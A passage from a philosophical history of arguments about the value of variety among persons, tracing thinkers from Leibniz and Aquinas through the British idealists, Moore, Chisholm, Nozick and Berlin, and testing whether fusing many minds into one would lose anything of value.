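The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defined perfection partly by variety. In the *Monadology* (1714), he says that a world is as perfect as possible when it combines the greatest possible variety with the greatest possible order. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he describes the best world as the simplest in its laws and the richest in what happens under them. A heap of rubble is varied but not very orderly, a tiled floor is orderly but not very varied, and a short equation that produces an endlessly intricate curve has a good deal of both qualities. Leibniz doesn't think the best world must contain every possible thing, because some possible things rule out others and God chooses the best combination. But he gives no scale for trading variety against order, so we can't tell from his formula which of two worlds is better if one is more varied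 and the other more orderly. The American philosopher Robert Nozick later built a general theory of value on a similar idea of unity in diversity.

Leibniz's most memorable case for variety is in section 124 of the *Theodicy* (1710). The French sceptic Pierre Bayle had argued that a ruler who loved virtue would make sure, if he could, that people always practised it without any vice. Leibniz replies that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one. He says that Midas was less rich when he had only gold, and that it would be unreasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, to sing only the airs from one opera, or to eat nothing but partridge. He adds that rational creatures need things that lack reason, since otherwise they would have nothing to think about.

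Leibniz's library example may show only that variety is useful because minds need something to think about. A thousand copies of Virgil are wasted in one library because the owner gets nothing from the second copy. If he gave them to a thousand pupils, each copy would do some good. A happy person is more like a pupil than a book, since her life is good for her whether or not anyone has met someone just like her. The example therefore supports variety among minds only if we judge the world as the owner judges his library, by looking over the whole collection, or if we already think that a varied collection is better even when nobody sees it.

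Leibniz didn't believe that two minds, or even two leaves, could be exactly alike. He tells of a gentleman whom Princess Sophia challenged to find two identical leaves, and who searched the gardens of Herrenhausen without success. For Leibniz, distinct things always differ in character. Each mind perceives the whole universe from its own point of view, just as a town looks different from each side, so the universe is in a way multiplied by the number of minds. This gives him a reason to want minds to be both many and different. A single great mind that saw every side of the town equally well would still lack the view of a person walking up from the east, who sees some things clearly and others dimly or not at all.

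In his 1702 essay *Reflections on the Doctrine of a Single Universal Spirit*, Leibniz argues against the Averroists, Spinoza and various mystics, who held that there is only one spirit. Some of them compared it to a breath of air that makes different sounds in the pipes of an organ, and others thought that souls return to it like drops to the ocean. Leibniz answers that experience shows that each of us is a particular thing that thinks and wills, distinct from others who think and will differently. If there were only one spirit, it would believe one thing in me and the opposite in you.

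A single spirit could hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing, as most people do, if it never compared its thoughts in me with its thoughts in you. But then something in the spirit must keep the two sets of thoughts apart, and that barrier would separate them in most of the ways we ordinarily expect two people's thoughts to be separate.

### Unlike kinds and lower kinds

Without a creator, Aquinas's second premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that no one human life can contain every kind of good. Nobody can be a lifelong hermit and also bring up six children. But the first premise fails because there is no divine goodness for the world to represent, so we need some other reason to think that the variety of goods matters as well as the amount. Whether variety matters in this way is the point in dispute, and it remains so when later philosophers such as William MacAskill appeal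 to plenitude. The second premise is also about lives of limited size, and a merged mind might be able to have both the hermit's solitude and the parent's family life.

It is even harder to justify inferior kinds of being. In *The Diversity among Things in General*, Aquinas says that a difference of species always involves inequality, because species are like numbers, each of which differs from the next by a unit. If every kind of thing could be ranked on one scale, a world with many kinds would have to contain higher and lower ones. But as Lovejoy notes, Aristotle had already seen that one animal may be superior to another in one respect and inferior in a different one. The hermit and the parent can likewise differ without either being inferior. Without the comparison to numbers, the argument supports having different kinds but gives no special reason to have lower ones.

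Aquinas has other arguments for inequality. He says that an animal would be ruined if all its parts had the dignity of eyes, and that a house needs a foundation as well as a roof. These parts are good because of what they do for the whole. In a passage from the *Summa contra Gentiles* that First Things also prints, he says that a creature is more like God if it is good and can also do good to others, and that this requires unequal creatures. But a doctor and a teacher can help each other without either being the higher sort of person, as Aristotle's citizens do when they exchange what they make.

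The example of the stone makes the argument look easier to accept than it is, because being a stone isn't bad for the stone. Aquinas also says that the lion could not live unless the ass were killed, and that a universe with no evil in it would not be as good as this one, so the ass suffers for the sake of variety. Plotinus's comparison with a peasant in a play doesn't fit this case, because the actor has a life outside the play and the ass has no other life.

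Origen thought that unequal treatment would be unjust unless creatures had earned it. Aquinas replies that this applies to rewards but not to creation, because nobody yet exists to deserve anything. That may explain why creating unequal creatures isn't unjust, but it doesn't explain why a world where lions eat asses is better than one whose creatures are just as different but don't have to eat each other.

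## Individuality and the Absolute, 1792 to 1918

Leibniz valued variety as part of a world that God had chosen to create. In 1791 and 1792 the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt argued that no one can develop fully without the variety that other people provide. John Stuart Mill took up his argument in England. Meanwhile, other philosophers held that separate persons are only appearances of a single reality. In Britain this led to a long dispute about whether a person exists in their own right or is more like a feature of something larger.

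### One perfection at a time

Humboldt expected trouble from the Prussian censors, so he published only parts of *The Sphere and Duties of Government* in his lifetime. In its second chapter he says that the true end of human beings is to develop their powers into a harmonious whole. This requires freedom, and it also requires a variety of situations, because even the freest person develops badly in uniform surroundings.

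His reason is that a person can put real energy into only one activity at a time. Part of the remedy is to connect one's activities, so that earlier and later ones strengthen the present one. The other part is to associate with other people. At any stage of life, each of us shows only one of the perfections of which human character is capable, but in company we can share in those that others show. People must be close enough to take something from each other and independent enough to make it their own. They must also differ enough to find something to admire in each other, while still being able to understand each other. The American philosopher John Rawls later used this idea in his account of society as a social union.

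Aquinas had said much the same of creatures in general, that one supplies what another lacks. Neither argument shows why a being that could display every perfection at once would need others. Humboldt comes close to admitting this when he says that people have been losing energy from one generation to the next, and that it might be a blessing if the whole species were as one man. He seems to be regretting the waste rather than proposing fusion, but the remark suggests that he most values the full development of human powers, and that many people are needed because each is limited. But his highest ideal of living together is a union in which everyone develops from their own inmost nature and for their own sake, and a merged mind would have no members who could develop in this way.

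### What Mill valued in individuality

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), quotes Humboldt at length and gives several reasons for individuality that should persuade even people who don't care about it:

- People make mistakes, so they need "experiments of living" to find out which ways of life are good, just as they need free discussion to find out which opinions are true.
- People differ in what makes them happy and helps them grow. One pattern of life will no more fit everybody than one pair of boots will.
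- Progress comes from individuals, so a free society has as many possible sources of improvement as it has members. Mill thinks that Europe kept improving because its people and nations were so unlike, and that China stood still for thousands of years because it made its people alike.

In all three arguments, Mill values individuality as a means. The historical claim is the weakest, because he offers no test of it and few historians would now accept his description of China. Mill himself puts a time limit on the first argument, saying that diversity of opinion is good until people are much better at recognising all sides of the truth. The second would no longer hold if people were all alike.

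But Mill also complains that people hardly ever see individual spontaneity as having intrinsic worth. He calls the free development of individuality an essential part of well-being, and imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He says it would be a considerable loss to replace the men and women of his day with these machines, even though he considers those people "starved specimens" of what human beings could be. Since the machines would do all the work, the loss must lie in what the people are. He also says that a person with some common sense does best to live in his own way because it is his own, not because it is the best way.

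Mill's claim that individuality is part of well-being doesn't imply that variety is good in itself. Suppose two sisters who have never met each think hard about how to live, and both take up beekeeping in similar villages. Each sister's life is entirely her own, even though it resembles the other's. Mill expects free people to turn out differently because he thinks their natures differ, so variety is mainly a result of what he values. The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, who attacked *On Liberty* in 1873, replied that "variety is not in itself good". He pointed out that a nation of sober people would be better than one in which half the people were drunkards, though less diverse. Mill could agree with this and still hold that individuality is part of well-being.

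Mill does go further in one place, where he wants educated people to see that differences are good "even though not for the better". Taken alone, this looks like a claim that unlikeness is good in itself, but he may mean only that differences are useful even when they don't look like improvements. He has just explained that meeting someone unlike us shows us the faults of our own type and lets us combine the strengths of both in something better than either. This hope of combining strengths is also a problem for anyone who values variety for its own sake. Mill says it is better to be Pericles, the Athenian statesman, than either the brilliant, unprincipled Alcibiades or the stern reformer John Knox, because Pericles would have everything good that was in Knox. If so, a world in which everyone was a Pericles might be better than a mixed one, and Mill doesn't say why it wouldn't be.

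### Schopenhauer on compassion

Humboldt and Mill took it for granted that there are many people. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought this was true only of appearances. He argued as follows:

1. Two things of exactly the same kind can be two only if they differ in place or time.
2. Space and time, as Immanuel Kant had argued, belong to the way we perceive things, not to things as they are in themselves.
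3. So what exists in itself is not many.

Schopenhauer called this underlying reality "will", a blind striving that appears as every stone, animal and person. He admired the Upanishads and quoted "you are that" in support. But Shankara's Brahman is bliss, whereas Schopenhauer's will is never satisfied for long, and becoming one with it would benefit nobody. He recommended instead that we stop willing. So although he thought our distinctness was an illusion, he didn't hold the dissolution thesis.

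Schopenhauer's view of character creates a problem for his argument. He believed that each person has an innate and unchangeable character, that characters differ enormously, and that they belong to the thing in itself and not merely to appearance. If so, some differences between people don't depend on space and time. In a late essay he conceded that individuality has roots in the thing in itself, but he declined to say how deep they go.

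Schopenhauer uses the unity of the will to explain compassion. In his 1840 essay on the basis of morality, he argues that every action ultimately aims at someone's good or harm. If it aims at the agent's own, it is egoistic and has no moral worth. An action has moral worth only when another person's suffering moves me directly, as my own does. This requires that I somehow be identified with the other person, so that the difference between us is at least partly removed. Schopenhauer finds this astonishing, even though it happens every day, and he thinks only metaphysics can explain it. His explanation is that compassionate people sense that they and the sufferer are fundamentally the same being.

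But compassion seems to need the other to be someone else, and some of the best evidence comes from Schopenhauer. The Italian writer Ubaldo Cassina had suggested that in compassion we imagine ourselves in the sufferer's place and briefly take the pain for our own. Schopenhauer replies that we remain aware throughout that the other person is suffering and we are not, and that we feel the distress "in his person". This is a better description than Cassina's, because someone who really mistook a stranger's broken leg for her own would look for a doctor for herself, not for the stranger.

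If the stranger is me, however, helping him looks like egoism, which by Schopenhauer's rule would have no moral worth. The German philosopher Max Scheler made a related objection in 1913, arguing that fellow-feeling requires a distance between persons and that theories which merge them explain it away. Schopenhauer can reply that egoism means favouring the one individual I appear to be, and that compassionate people don't work out that the sufferer is themselves before deciding to help. This reply answers the charge of egoism, but it also makes the metaphysics less necessary. If another's pain can move me without that reasoning, a mother can sit up with a feverish child because the child is ill, whether or not the two are ultimately one.

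Another objection to Schopenhauer's explanation is that if compassion came from sensing that we are one being, we should expect to feel other people's joys as well as their pain. Yet he says that a contented person leaves us indifferent or makes us envious. He answers that pleasure is only the removal of pain, so there is nothing positive to share. Anyone who doubts this theory of pleasure, or who has been delighted by a friend's good news, has some reason to doubt the explanation.

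### Selves as parts of the Absolute

Most British philosophers of the late nineteenth century who denied that separate persons are fully real were more hopeful about what lay behind them. They called it the Absolute, meaning the whole of reality, which F. H. Bradley of Oxford understood as a single harmonious experience. In *Appearance and Reality* (1893), Bradley argued that separate things joined by relations can't be ultimately real. Suppose Anna and Ben are friends. If their friendship is something in addition to the two of them, a further relation must connect it to each of them, another must connect that relation, and so on without end. If it is nothing in addition to them, it doesn't connect them. Bertrand Russell and many later philosophers answered that a relation isn't an extra object that needs connecting, because relating things is all it does. If they are right, Bradley's argument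 gives no reason to think Anna and Ben are less real than the whole they belong to.

In *Ethical Studies* (1876), Bradley also gave an argument that depends less on logic. He thought that nothing definite would be left of a person without everything that comes from family, language, country and work, so the individual outside a community is an abstraction. This may show that other people have shaped all of us, but one thing can shape another without the two being parts of each other, as a potter shapes a bowl.

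The odd idea that a person might be an adjective comes from Bradley's logic. He held that every judgement, whatever its grammatical subject, ascribes some character to reality as a whole, so "Anna is tired" would mean roughly that reality is such that Anna is tired. Stout, in *Mr. Bradley's Theory of Judgment*, agrees that whatever we say must ultimately be about something concrete, but finds it "a gigantic paradox" that there should be only one concrete thing to talk about.

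Bernard Bosanquet, Bradley's ally, worked out what this meant for the value of persons in lectures at Edinburgh in 1911 and 1912. He understood individuality as completeness. A thing is more individual the less we need anything outside it to make sense of it, so only the Absolute is fully individual, and you and I are fragments. But he wanted the fragments to differ. McTaggart (1912), a Cambridge philosopher who reviewed the lectures, quotes his definition of a "world" as a system in which each member contributes to the unity of the whole through the peculiarities that make it distinct. The members of a world belong together because they differ, like the instruments in an orchestra, whereas a class groups things that resemble each other, such as sheep. So Bosanquet cares a great deal about qualitative variety and much less about numerical distinctness. Of the four ways of spending a pleasant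 hour, he has most reason to choose the merged mind with the varied experience.

Bosanquet says people feel distinct because nobody else can have their feelings. According to the Gifford Archives' summary, he considers this distinctness an illusion and holds that souls find their worth in belonging to the universe and taking part in it. He thinks the content of someone's mind, such as their interests, beliefs and loyalties, makes them a self, and other people can share this content. A chemist may have more in common with a colleague in another country than with herself at the age of six. On this account, the distinctness of two people is a difference in the quality of what they experience.

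Bosanquet's view can't be the whole account. Three exact copies of the listener at the quartet don't differ in quality, so on his view they should be one person. Yet if one of them began to feel a toothache, the other two wouldn't. Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher and theologian, identified the mistake in an essay for *Personal Idealism* (1902). The collection objected that both naturalism and the philosophy of the Absolute made personality an illusion. Rashdall says that a person is essentially what he is for himself, not what others can know about him. For example, someone could know everything about another person's pain without feeling it.

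### Ends or fragments

The Scottish idealist Andrew Seth Pringle-Pattison was Bosanquet's most persistent critic, though he agreed that reality is spiritual. In 1887 he had called each self "perfectly impervious" to every other. *The Idea of God in the Light of Recent Philosophy* (Pringle-Pattison, 1920) starts from Bosanquet's work and makes the more moderate claim that persons depend on the whole but are not absorbed in it. The book consists of lectures he gave in 1912 and 1913 and published during the First World War.

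Pringle-Pattison thinks each person is a unique expression of the universe and also an end, someone for whose sake things are worth doing. Bosanquet had called the universe a place of "soul-making", a phrase he took from the poet John Keats, because suffering and effort turn unformed creatures into souls. Pringle-Pattison asks what the point would be if the souls, once made, were merely material for something else. He argues that there is no value apart from persons who realise or enjoy it, so a world that absorbed them would lose what had made it worth having.

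Bosanquet can answer that nothing of value would be lost, because everything people care about would survive in the Absolute. He thinks that when we hope to live on, we should really want the things we value to go on. This is plausible for a scientific discovery, since a chemist may care more that people have the cure than that she is there to see it. It is much less plausible for love or courage. A widow who misses her husband doesn't just want kindness and good jokes to exist somewhere, and a perfect being with nothing to fear can't be brave.

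By 1918 the dispute had narrowed to whether finite individuals have a "substantive" or an "adjectival" mode of being, the subject of a symposium held by the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London. A substantive, or noun, names a thing that has qualities, such as an apple, while an adjective names a quality, such as red, which can't exist unless something has it. *Life and finite individuality* (Carr, Haldane and colleagues, 1918) contains the symposium papers, by Bosanquet, Pringle-Pattison, Stout and the politician and philosopher Viscount Haldane.

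Bosanquet, in *Life and Finite Individuality*, divides his opponents' arguments into two groups. The first starts from the fact that persons exist as individuals and adds that every individual thing is an ultimate subject. He objects that this applies equally to stones and parts of stones, so it gives spiritual beings no special standing. The second starts from what persons aim at. In morality and religion they claim to be free and responsible, and to remain themselves even in society or in union with God. Bosanquet replies that these claims describe a unity the self is trying to reach but doesn't yet find in itself. He allows persons a solid claim to be substantive, but only indirectly, once they admit that their immediate self is better described as adjectival.

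Bengtsson (2016), in *In Defence of the Personal Idealist Conception of the Finite Self, 1*, points out that Pringle-Pattison accepted the adjectival theory in so far as it means "denial of unrelated reals". Pringle-Pattison and Bosanquet therefore agreed that no person exists in isolation, but disagreed about whether this makes a person a feature of something else. That doesn't seem to follow. A wave depends on the sea and is just a way the sea moves, but a fish depends on the sea without being one of its movements. Bosanquet needs to show that people are like waves, and the incompleteness of their lives doesn't show this, since a fish looking for food is incomplete too.

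His objection about stones is stronger. If persons' only claim to be ends is that each is one thing and not another, stones have the same claim. But Bengtsson notes that an individual need not be a self, and that one that isn't a self is easier to reduce to a property of a larger whole. A person, unlike a stone, has experience, and Rashdall's point was that experience belongs to somebody. Haldane's philosophy suggests that the symposium's question was badly put. He had long held that a mind is that for which objects exist, so it is a mistake to treat it as an object at all, whether as a thing or as a quality.

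### McTaggart's community of lovers

McTaggart agreed with Bosanquet that all reality is spiritual and forms a perfect whole, and with Pringle-Pattison that persons are fully real. In *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology*, McTaggart (1901) argues that the Absolute is made up of persons but isn't one itself. If every unity of minds were a person, he says, then a college, a goose club (whose members saved together for their Christmas dinners) and a gang of thieves would be persons too. The members of such a group are aware of its unity, but there is no further mind that is aware of the members. In *McTaggart, John McTaggart Ellis (1866-1925)*, Broad (1937) describes the result as "a perfect society of eternal spirits related by love", without a God.

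McTaggart looks for a relation in which two minds are in complete harmony, and finds it in love. In knowledge, the mind has to fit its object, so it is at fault if they disagree. In action, the object has to fit the will, and we try to change the object if it doesn't. Love doesn't require either side to conform to the other, because the lover treats the beloved as having the same standing as the lover. McTaggart concludes that perfect spirits would love, and that love needs at least two of them.

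The point about love doesn't depend on the view that reality is a perfect harmony of eternal minds, which few philosophers now accept. If love between persons is the best thing there is, then fusion would destroy it, even if the resulting mind were very happy. Ramprasad objected to becoming sugar for much the same reason. A merged mind might be able to love itself, but that would be different and probably poorer, since it couldn't include being glad that someone else exists.

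McTaggart still doesn't value plurality for its own sake. In 1908 he argued that only conscious beings and their states are good as ends, so a society is good only because its members' lives are. He needs many persons only because love requires them. It is also unclear whether they need to differ from each other. He thinks a quality may cause us to love someone, but we don't love them in proportion to their qualities, and we go on loving them even when the quality that caused our love turns out to be trivial. If so, there seems to be no reason why two people who were exactly alike couldn't love each other. His ideal is close to Ramanuja's heaven, in which souls remain many but are almost indistinguishable.

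### James and the view from outside

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, told an Oxford audience in 1908 that he disliked the Absolute. He published the lectures the next year as *A Pluralistic Universe*. In them he distinguished the "all-form" of reality, in which everything is part of one complete experience, from the "each-form", in which things are connected to their neighbours but no experience includes everything. He compared the pluralist's world to a federal republic and the monist's to an empire.

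One of his arguments challenges Bosanquet's claim that the Absolute preserves everything we value. The Absolute is supposed to contain my experience together with everyone else's, but my experience includes ignorance. Someone waiting for a lover's letter doesn't know what it says. A mind that included both the writer and the person waiting would know, so it couldn't experience the waiting as that person does. The Absolute must therefore either leave out some of our experience or contain it in a changed form. The same problem arises for fusion, because a merged mind couldn't keep unchanged any experience that depended on one member's ignorance of another's experience.

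In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James argued that minds can't combine. If twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, he said, there is no consciousness of the whole sentence, however tightly we pack the men together. By 1908 he had changed his mind and believed that our minds may be parts of wider ones. He rejected only the idea of a mind that includes everything, so his pluralism allows a good deal of fusion between minds.

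James had given a reason to want many minds in 1899, when he wrote that it takes many people to see the worth of life, because no point of view is public and universal. He described travelling through the mountains of North Carolina, where settlers had cut down the forest and put up ugly cabins among the stumps. James saw only destruction until his driver told him how happy people there were to get another valley under cultivation. To the settlers, the stumps were a record of hard work and victory. Leibniz had said something similar about seeing a town from different sides. James adds that what we miss from our own side may be what makes someone's life valuable. Other minds therefore help us know what is valuable, but they are more than useful, because the settlers' pride is itself valuable.

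These philosophers disagree about what would go wrong if everyone fused into one mind with all their interests and talents intact. Pringle-Pattison would say that the people for whose sake those things mattered had gone, and McTaggart would say that nobody was left to love. Mill would presumably regret the loss of people who choose their own way of life. Bosanquet wouldn't much regret losing the privacy of feelings. He would be far more troubled if everyone stayed separate but became alike, because he thought a world had to be made of parts that differ. Schopenhauer might regret neither change, since he didn't think individual life was worth its suffering.

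Bosanquet's position also offers a consolation that the pluralists can't, because it holds that nothing of value is ever finally lost. James thought this consolation was the main attraction of the Absolute. But he wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that he would rather live in a universe with "real losses and real losers" than in one where the whole was already safe.

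## Unity and variety in theories of intrinsic value, 1889 to 1986

The idealists argued mainly about what persons are, and drew conclusions about their value from that. Other philosophers of the time started with value. They asked whether two good things together are worth exactly the sum of their separate values. If they aren't, the value of a group of minds may depend on how different its members are, or how closely they belong together, as well as on how well each life goes.

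### Two worlds with nobody in them

The English philosopher G. E. Moore had studied under McTaggart at Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) points out that McTaggart, Rashdall and Franz Brentano, who taught in Vienna, already held views similar to those in Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), despite the book's reputation as revolutionary. Moore's isolation test separates what is good in itself from what is only useful by considering whether a thing would be good if it existed quite alone. Medicine fails the test, because in a universe that contained only medicine there would be nobody to cure.

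In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia*, Moore argues against Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the previous generation. Sidgwick held that nothing is good apart from its relation to some consciousness or feeling, and that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it. Moore asks us to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, all in perfect proportion. The other is "simply one heap of filth". Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist. He needs Sidgwick to concede only that, if we could achieve nothing better, we would have some reason to produce the beautiful world rather than the ugly one.

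One reply is that people who picture the beautiful world are contemplating it, so their preference may show only that they enjoy doing so. Moore himself conceded in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. In *Ethics* (1912) he suggested that nothing is intrinsically good unless it contains some consciousness. Livermore, who values variety of experience, sees no moral difference between the two worlds, because nobody experiences anything in either.

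Variety among minds differs somewhat from unseen scenery. Suppose ten thousand hermits live utterly different lives and never hear of one another. Taken literally, Sidgwick's claim allows the variety of their lives to matter, because the hermits are conscious. But some people accept the claim because they think anything good must make a difference to someone's experience, and they would have to say this variety is worth nothing. To apply the isolation test here, we would have to imagine all the hermits as a single collection. Baum and Owe have recently adapted the test in this way.

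### What a whole adds to its parts

Moore introduces his principle of organic wholes in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia*. An organic whole is one whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His example is someone's consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness doesn't seem to have much value by itself either, since we are conscious of many things that don't matter. Yet consciousness of the beautiful object is worth far more than the value of the object plus the value of consciousness.

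Hegel's followers also talked about organic wholes, and often meant that the parts have no significance apart from the whole. Moore argues instead that a part has exactly the same intrinsic value inside the whole as outside it. A valuable whole can have parts that aren't valuable, just as two stones are two in number though neither stone is two. If a living arm would have no intrinsic value without the body, then it has none as part of the body, however much the body's value depends on it. This is a problem for Bosanquet, who held that souls find their worth in belonging to the universe. By Moore's reasoning, a soul that has value only as a part has no intrinsic value, though it belongs to a whole that does.

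In *The Ideal*, Moore says that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the greatest goods we know, and that it is much better for two admirable people to exist than only one. He imagines someone who spends eternity enjoying lovely scenery and the company of admirable people, all of which is an illusion. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and companions were real, because it would lack the value of the companions' own existence and because the person's beliefs would be false. He even thinks something is missing if the person who exists is exactly like the one we love but is someone else.

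So Moore has reasons to want more than one mind and to care which minds exist. But he gives no reason here for the minds to differ, and his two admirable people could be exact copies of each other.

### Two unlike goods

Brentano's *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong* grew out of a lecture he gave to the Vienna Law Society in 1889, according to Olson's *Brentano's Metaethics*. Brentano held that a thing is good if it is correct to love it, where "love" covers any favourable attitude. In *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm developed suggestions by Brentano and his students. One principle he reconstructed is *bonum variationis*, the good of variation, according to which two unlike goods are better together than two like ones, other things being equal.

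Let A and A′ be exactly alike and let B be something different. If V stands for value, the principle is:

If V(A) = V(A′) = V(B), then V(A and B) > V(A and A′).

Suppose that an hour with a painting is worth 10 points and an hour of music is also worth 10. There is a second painting exactly like the first, and an hour with that is worth 10 as well. The pairs might then have these values:

| Pair | Sum of the parts | Value of the pair |
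|---|---|---|
| The two paintings | 20 | 20 |
| A painting and the music | 20 | 23 |

The extra 3 points belong to the pair. Neither hour becomes better, just as being two is a property of Moore's pair of stones and not of either stone. The principle would also hold if the pair of like goods were worth 17 and the varied pair 20, because it leaves open whether variety adds value or repetition reduces it. The difference would matter to someone deciding whether to create a second copy of a happy person, since on the lower figures the second of two like goods adds only 7 points instead of 10.

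Chisholm makes a stronger claim with his own example, which Carlson (2016) sets out in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde*. Even if one painting is better than a piece of music, the music together with a second painting may be better than the two paintings. Similarly, a spoon is usually more useful at breakfast than a knife, but a spoon and a knife are better than two spoons.

Adding the same thing to each side has reversed the ranking, which never happens with weights. If one suitcase is heavier than another, it is still heavier after we put identical bricks in both. Carlson calls this property monotonicity and argues that we can meaningfully add values only if they have it. If he is right, Chisholm's example shows that values don't strictly have sums, and points like those in the table are only an illustration. The example still works, because it relies only on judgements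 about which things are better than others. Carlson suggests that we might define an organic whole as one that violates monotonicity.

Someone who wants to keep the view that a whole's value is the sum of its parts' values could say that the music becomes better when a painting accompanies it. Carlson objects that this is arbitrary, because we could just as well say that the second painting becomes better beside the music, or that the two paintings become worse beside each other. It seems simpler to attribute the extra value to the pair.

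Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives a more practical objection. Lack of variety is boring, so perhaps we prefer the mixed pair only because variety is useful. Noah Lemos, in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value* (2010), still thinks that variety is a serious problem for theories that add up values. We can stipulate that the second painting gives as much pleasure as the first, but it is hard to be sure that our preferences reflect this. A cleaner test is to give the two hours to two strangers, neither of whom knows what the other is doing, so that neither can be bored by the repetition. Many people's preference for the mixed pair will probably weaken in this case, which suggests that boredom explained some of it.

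Chisholm's example gives no reason for the two hours to belong to different people, and a single mind could have both.

### Nozick's degrees of organic unity

Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposed that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity. A thing has more organic unity the more diverse its material is and the more tightly it unifies that material. Nozick took the idea from how people judge paintings and extended it to living things and to scientific theories, which explain many different facts with a few laws. His organic unity resembles Leibniz's combination of variety with order. Moore had used "organic" differently, to mean only that the value of a whole isn't the sum of the values of its parts, and he gave no general rule about which wholes are valuable.

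Nozick gave no formula. But Christian von Ehrenfels, one of Brentano's pupils, had suggested in 1916 that we rank forms by multiplying their unity by the multiplicity of their parts, so that a rose ranks above a heap of sand. His rule is a convenient way to see how Nozick's account might apply to groups of minds. The scores out of 10 here are invented:

| Group | Diversity | Unity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
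| Strangers on a railway platform | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Clones who agree about everything | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| A village that runs its own lifeboat | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| A fused mind with one simple experience | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A fused mind with all the villagers' skills and interests | 8 | 9 | 72 |

The strangers score badly because almost nothing unites them, and the clones because they have so few differences to unite. Nozick's account therefore supports neither pure diversity nor pure unity. The village would be worse if its people stopped cooperating or if they all became mechanics.

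The last row is a problem for anyone who hoped the account would favour separate minds. If fusion could preserve everything that differs between the villagers, the fused mind would be better than the village. A defender of the village can answer that separate wills and points of view are part of the diversity, and that fusion would destroy them. If this reduced the fused mind's diversity to 5, its product would be 45 and the village would have the higher product. But we would then have to decide how much the villagers' separateness matters before we could compare the two.

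Another defence of the village is that each villager is also an organic unity. If we count the value of every person as well as the value of the village, fusion replaces hundreds of valuable things with one. Counting each person also strengthens the case for the clones. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, Moore wrote in 1922 that anything exactly like a thing with intrinsic value must have that value to the same degree. If so, each clone's life is as good as the original's, and the clones fall short only as a group. We would still need a rule for combining the members' value with the group's, and different rules could lead to opposite conclusions about fusion.

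### Unified evils and ugly patches

Some terrible things are both diverse and tightly unified. The Atlantic slave trade joined shipowners, bankers, insurers, planters and courts in several countries into one system. Someone who accepts Nozick's account could reply that the trade tore apart the families and lives of the people it enslaved, so the larger whole had little unity. The trade did tear them apart, but it was evil because of what people suffered, and running it more smoothly wouldn't have made it better. We could count only unity around good purposes, but then we would need a separate account of which purposes are good, and organic unity would no longer explain all value.

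Moore avoids this difficulty because organic wholes in his sense can be bad. Heathwood gives the example of someone who takes pleasure in another person's suffering. If pleasure is good and suffering is bad, simple addition implies that the pleasure makes things better, but the combination seems at least as bad as the suffering alone. The principle about unlike goods also avoids the difficulty because it applies only to goods, so it doesn't imply that a torturer makes the world better by varying his methods.

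Unity is also hard to measure. Stirling's formula gives a score for diversity once we agree on how far apart the kinds are, but unity comes in several forms, and it isn't clear how to put them on one scale. The organs of a body keep one another alive, a lifeboat crew has a common purpose, and a fused mind would have a single stream of experience. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore points out that causal dependence between parts doesn't show that either has any value, and that parts of a picture may be essential to its value without depending on each other causally. The result also depends on which parts we count. A beetle's body unifies a huge number of unlike molecules, while a friendship unifies two people, so the beetle could score higher unless we have some reason to ignore the molecules.

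These philosophers may also have mistaken a standard of beauty for a standard of goodness. The Scottish-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson had explained beauty as "uniformity amidst variety" in 1725. Heathwood finds organic wholes especially convincing when the value is aesthetic, since an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. But a miserable person who improves the composition of his society in this way does not benefit from it.

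In his 1903 review of Brentano's *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Moore agreed that everything good in itself is worthy of love, but denied that everything worthy of love is good. A beautiful object may deserve our love even if we have little or no reason to bring it into existence. Similarly, we could say that people are right to admire a varied population but have no duty to produce one. In *The Ideal*, Moore also suggests defining a thing as beautiful if contemplating it with admiration is good in itself. If a population's variety is valuable only because it is beautiful in this sense, most of the value lies in somebody's admiring it, and nobody is there to admire the ten thousand hermits.

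People who value variety can return to Livermore's comparison with equality, since hardly anyone thinks caring about equality is just a matter of taste. But someone who is worse off than others can complain about inequality, while someone enjoying a string quartet has nothing to complain about if two other people are enjoying it in exactly the same way.

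## Arguments for plural and irreplaceable persons, 1958 to 2011

Chisholm and Nozick judged a collection as a whole. Other philosophers of the later twentieth century considered what one person must leave out of a life, what people can do only with someone else, and why we wouldn't exchange a friend for a better one. Few of them had fusion in mind, so we have to work out what their arguments imply about it.

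### Goods that don't fit in one life

Many philosophers have believed that all genuine goods must in the end fit together. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, Isaiah Berlin traces this belief from Plato to the last followers of Hegel and Marx, and blames it more than any other for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great ideals. If people could reach a perfect state in which goods never conflict, any way of getting there would seem justified. Freedom to choose would also matter little, because nobody would face a painful choice again.

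Berlin argues that ordinary experience gives us no reason to believe in a state where values never conflict. Justice conflicts with generosity, and public loyalties with private ones. He doesn't think better planning could end these conflicts, because he holds that "we cannot have everything" is a necessary truth.

Berlin uses this to defend freedom. To make it a defence of plurality, we have to add the premise that it is better for every good to exist somewhere than for the world to have more of a few. Then, if no life can contain every good, there must be many different lives. Berlin doesn't argue for the added premise, and a similar one is missing from Aquinas's case for variety once we remove the creator.

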